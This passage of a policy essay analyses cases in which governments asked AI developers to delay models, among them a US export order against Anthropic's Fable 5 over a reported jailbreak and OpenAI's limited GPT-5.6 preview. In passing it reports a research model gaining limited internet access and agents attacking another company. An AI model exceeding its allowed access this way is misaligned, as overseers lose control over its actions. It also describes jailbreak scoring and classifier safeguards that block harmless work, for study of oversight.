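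Anthropic complied with an order that some lawyers considered legally weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't written the export rules for systems that people use over the internet. There is no sign that Anthropic challenged the order in court. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed papers to sell shares to the public. Even if it expected to win, months without its best model could have cost it more than complying.

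The Department of Commerce issued the order, but there is no sign that CAISI, its technical testing body, examined Amazon's finding beforehand. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only "verbal evidence". Over the next two weeks CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists later rated highly.

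Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic objected to the procedure rather than the principle. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

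By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Talks had stalled by Tuesday, with officials reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on general sale on 1 July.

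Anthropic changed the product by training a new classifier against the reported method. It blocks the method more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The price is that it also stops more harmless work during ordinary programming. Anthropic hasn't said how much more, but an invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests it blocks:

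- 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 malicious requests
- 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 harmless requests

About 95% of the blocked requests are then harmless, and programmers deal with these blocks every day. Anthropic found that other models could already do everything the method unlocked. If so, blocking the requests did little to make the public safer.

The promises that came with the deal may matter more. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. By Anthropic's own account, it also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers working beside them. It also promised computing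 power for government research. These voluntary commitments are close to what a sandbox authority would want from a participant.

Anthropic also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that a company and a government could agree on which ones call for action. The draft has four criteria:

1. how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
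2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily somebody could find it or learn about it

The June draft doesn't say how to combine the four scores, and Amazon's method shows why that matters. By Anthropic's account, the method would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. But it consisted essentially of asking the model to repair some code, so it would probably score high on the last two. Suppose the scores, out of ten, were 0, 2, 9 and 9. Adding them gives 20 out of 40, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Zero makes more sense, because a method that adds nothing is harmless however easy it is to find. A regulator using such a scale would also need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

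### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government approved

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of talks with the White House's science and technology office (OSTP) and the National Cyber Director's staff. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) links it to the voluntary reviews under the June executive order.

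OpenAI did as the government asked and released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models on 26 June as a "limited preview". The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that about 20 partners got access. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly than Altman had, saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. On 9 July, it released all three models to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* treats the review as something the company had to pass, though the executive order had made it voluntary.

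Nobody has published a specific finding behind the request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol fell short of the Critical level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete one without help. It was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on one hacking benchmark while using about a third as much output. That comparison may have been enough to prompt the request, because an official had told Axios after the Fable order that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

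The effect of the 13 days is unclear. OpenAI planned to use the preview to see whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking too much legitimate work, and outside experts kept attacking the model during that time. The company hasn't attributed any change in the product to the government's review. The trusted partners had two weeks' head start in looking for flaws in their own software, which could help if they had time to fix what they found. There were only about 20 partners, so most of the world's hospitals and banks got no head start.

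OpenAI reluctantly agreed to a two-week preview because it thought this was the fastest way to a wide release. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had also just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so the preview must have seemed a small concession, even without a threat from officials.

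### The objection to unwritten standards

"This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios after the Fable order. "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Cato Institute opposes licensing AI models and considers this arrangement worse. It argues that under a licensing law, an agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to particular risks, publish its reasons, and let companies appeal, while Congress sets the limits of the agency's power and can oversee its work. In June the White House published no standard, and Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations. Cato writes that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

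Cato also worries about favouritism. If an administration can use export controls or a "supply chain risk" label whenever it likes, it can punish companies for their politics and give safety as the reason. The worry is reasonable given Anthropic's history with this administration. Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" and of frightening people to get rules that suited it.

The administration's answer has to be pieced together from what officials said in June. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. On that view, the Fable order was an exceptional response to a particular security threat. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. He wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said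 that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

This argument has some merit, since a full licensing procedure with hearings and appeals could take months, while a real jailbreak might do its damage in a weekend. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons. Lutnick could have attached a page describing the vulnerability and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A fast procedure doesn't have to be secret, as the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders show.

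Cato goes too far in concluding that companies that don't submit to the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had submitted to them, letting the government attack Fable's safeguards before launch and telling officials the release date. If anything, the case suggests that cooperating before a release doesn't protect a company afterwards. That is a different problem and possibly a worse one for testers, because a developer that expects the same treatment either way has less reason to give them access.

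Unwritten standards also make the regulator's job harder because they can discourage companies from reporting problems. If a developer finds a weakness in its model just before launch and knows that such weaknesses lead to a two-day pause and a fix, it can report the problem and plan for the pause. If the response could be anything from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown, its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and the next customer to find a flaw in a partner's model may also hesitate to tell a cabinet secretary.

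### European regulators with a written law

European data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, had previously persuaded developers to wait. The GDPR lets them ban a company from using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applies these rules to Google and Meta because both have their European headquarters in Dublin.

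In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The DPC then announced that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, and that Bard would not launch that week. Google released Bard in the EU on 13 July. The DPC said that Google had by then given users clearer information and changed their privacy controls. Google also agreed to review the product after three months and report back.

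Meta's case took longer. In 2024 the company planned to train its AI models on public posts by adults who use Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The DPC, on behalf of the other European authorities, asked it to wait. On 14 June the DPC welcomed Meta's decision to pause, which it said had followed intensive engagement with the company. Meta called the request a setback for innovation in Europe. The DPC had asked for a pause in training, but Meta then also put off launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, arguing that it would be second-rate without European data.

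Nine months later, in March 2025, Meta released a limited version of Meta AI in the EU that it hadn't trained on EU users' data. In May the DPC reported that Meta had improved its training plans. People would get clearer notices, more time to respond and an easier objection form, and Meta would do more to remove identifying details. Meta began the training at the end of that month.

The DPC issued no formal ban in either case. It asked the companies to hold back and published short statements, but didn't spell out what would happen if they refused. In August 2024, it showed that it was willing to take legal action when it asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice before the court ruled, and made the commitment permanent the following month.

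The DPC's requests to Google and Meta were also informal, so informality alone doesn't explain what went wrong in Washington. Anthropic had no published rule to check its classifier against, whereas Google could look up what an impact assessment had to contain and then supply one. Meta knew which rights its users had and could argue about whether its plans respected them. A company that disagreed with the DPC could also have waited for a formal decision and appealed.

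The European cases are weaker evidence of how developers would respond if a model were dangerous. The DPC was worried about personal data, and nobody had found that Bard could help an attacker or that Meta AI would injure anyone. The concerns rested mostly on a missing document or a published plan, which an official can assess without running the model. A regulator that asks a company to hold back a model because of an uncertain test result will face more argument.

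### Pauses that no regulator is known to have requested

Developers have also held back without any known request from a government. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

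OpenAI also set itself a rule for pausing training and tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test at once. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as approval regulation would for releases, but no outsider can enforce it.

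According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic took a different view at the time, holding that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its published 186-page report. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. It later said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

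On 30 November Anthropic announced delays of its own, but reports differ about what it delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) instead describes a six-week delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which the company has put off from November to January for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also calls it a training delay.

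The most likely explanation is that Anthropic took several steps at once. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, but he doesn't say how many weeks that will take. He adds that it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes an open-ended pause. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

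OpenAI's two pauses lasted about as long as the delays the US government obtained, and Anthropic's six-week delay was longer. All three were much shorter than Meta's nine-month delay in Europe. The developers acted on their own findings, such as agents attacking another company or classifiers that weren't good enough, which supports the idea that evidence can change a developer's mind without an order. A regulator would have needed deep access to learn either of those things before a release. In an October interview or similar statement, covered in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also cited holding Mythos back for four months as proof that the company gives up revenue for safety.

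But a voluntary pause is easier for a company to accept than a requested one, because the company chooses a convenient time, decides what counts as enough progress and ends the pause when it likes. None of these pauses took a product away from paying customers. Pausing may also cost a company less than it seems to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. One day's share price can't show why, and investors may have concluded that the unreleased models were very powerful.

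There was also political pressure. Johnson notes that the announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which voters had turned against the AI industry, and that House Democrats had promised to regulate it. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint will be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and the speed of development. He rules out a complete halt to development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to reach advanced AI first. A developer that reasons this way will accept a delay of a few weeks more readily than a delay that lets its competitors overtake it.

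### What so few cases can establish

The four cases in which a government asked for a product to be held back look like this:

| | Evidence behind the request | Power behind it | Delay | Known change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Missing privacy documents | Ban on using data, large fines | One month | Clearer information and new privacy controls |
| Meta AI, 2024 | A published plan to train on users' posts | The same | Nine months | First EU version not trained on EU users' data |
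| Fable 5, 2026 | A customer's report of a weakness in the safeguards | Export controls | 18 days | A stricter classifier |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Concern about hacking ability, with no published finding | None stated, but Anthropic's order was two weeks old | 13 days | None that OpenAI has attributed to the review |

Every developer held back in the end. If the four were a random sample, the lowest rate of compliance p that fits this result at 95% confidence would be:

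p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.47

So even a perfect record in four cases is compatible with developers refusing about half the time. If the administration's account is right and Anthropic turned down the first request, only three of the four complied without an order. The limit then falls to about 25%:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.25

The four published cases aren't a random sample either. A developer that quietly agrees to wait has no reason to announce it, and an official whose request has failed may prefer not to mention it. Regulators probably also ask more often when they expect to succeed. Some of these effects raise the published rate of agreement and others lower it, so we can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower.

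The cases show that a government can stop a leading developer's model within hours, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic could cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening. If it had published the model's weights on 9 June, the order on 12 June would have achieved very little.

These cases can't show how developers respond to evidence alone, because each request came from a body that could impose serious consequences for refusal, or from colleagues of a body that had just done so. Utah's medical board, which had no such power, asked for a halt but got a safer pilot instead. Separating the effect of the evidence from the effect of the threat would require cases in which a body like AISI, which can't order anything, asked a developer to delay a model and the public learned what happened, but none are known.

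Governments didn't consistently respond more severely when the evidence was stronger. The harshest measure followed a report that independent experts found unimpressive. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after AISI's testers saw it break through their hardest network in every completed run, and no government is known to have asked the company to wait.

All four products also reached or returned to the market. The companies lost between two weeks and nine months of sales, and they could see how to satisfy the officials, whether by supplying a document, changing a setting or training a classifier. Nobody has yet asked a leading developer to permanently abandon a finished model because its danger could not be fixed.
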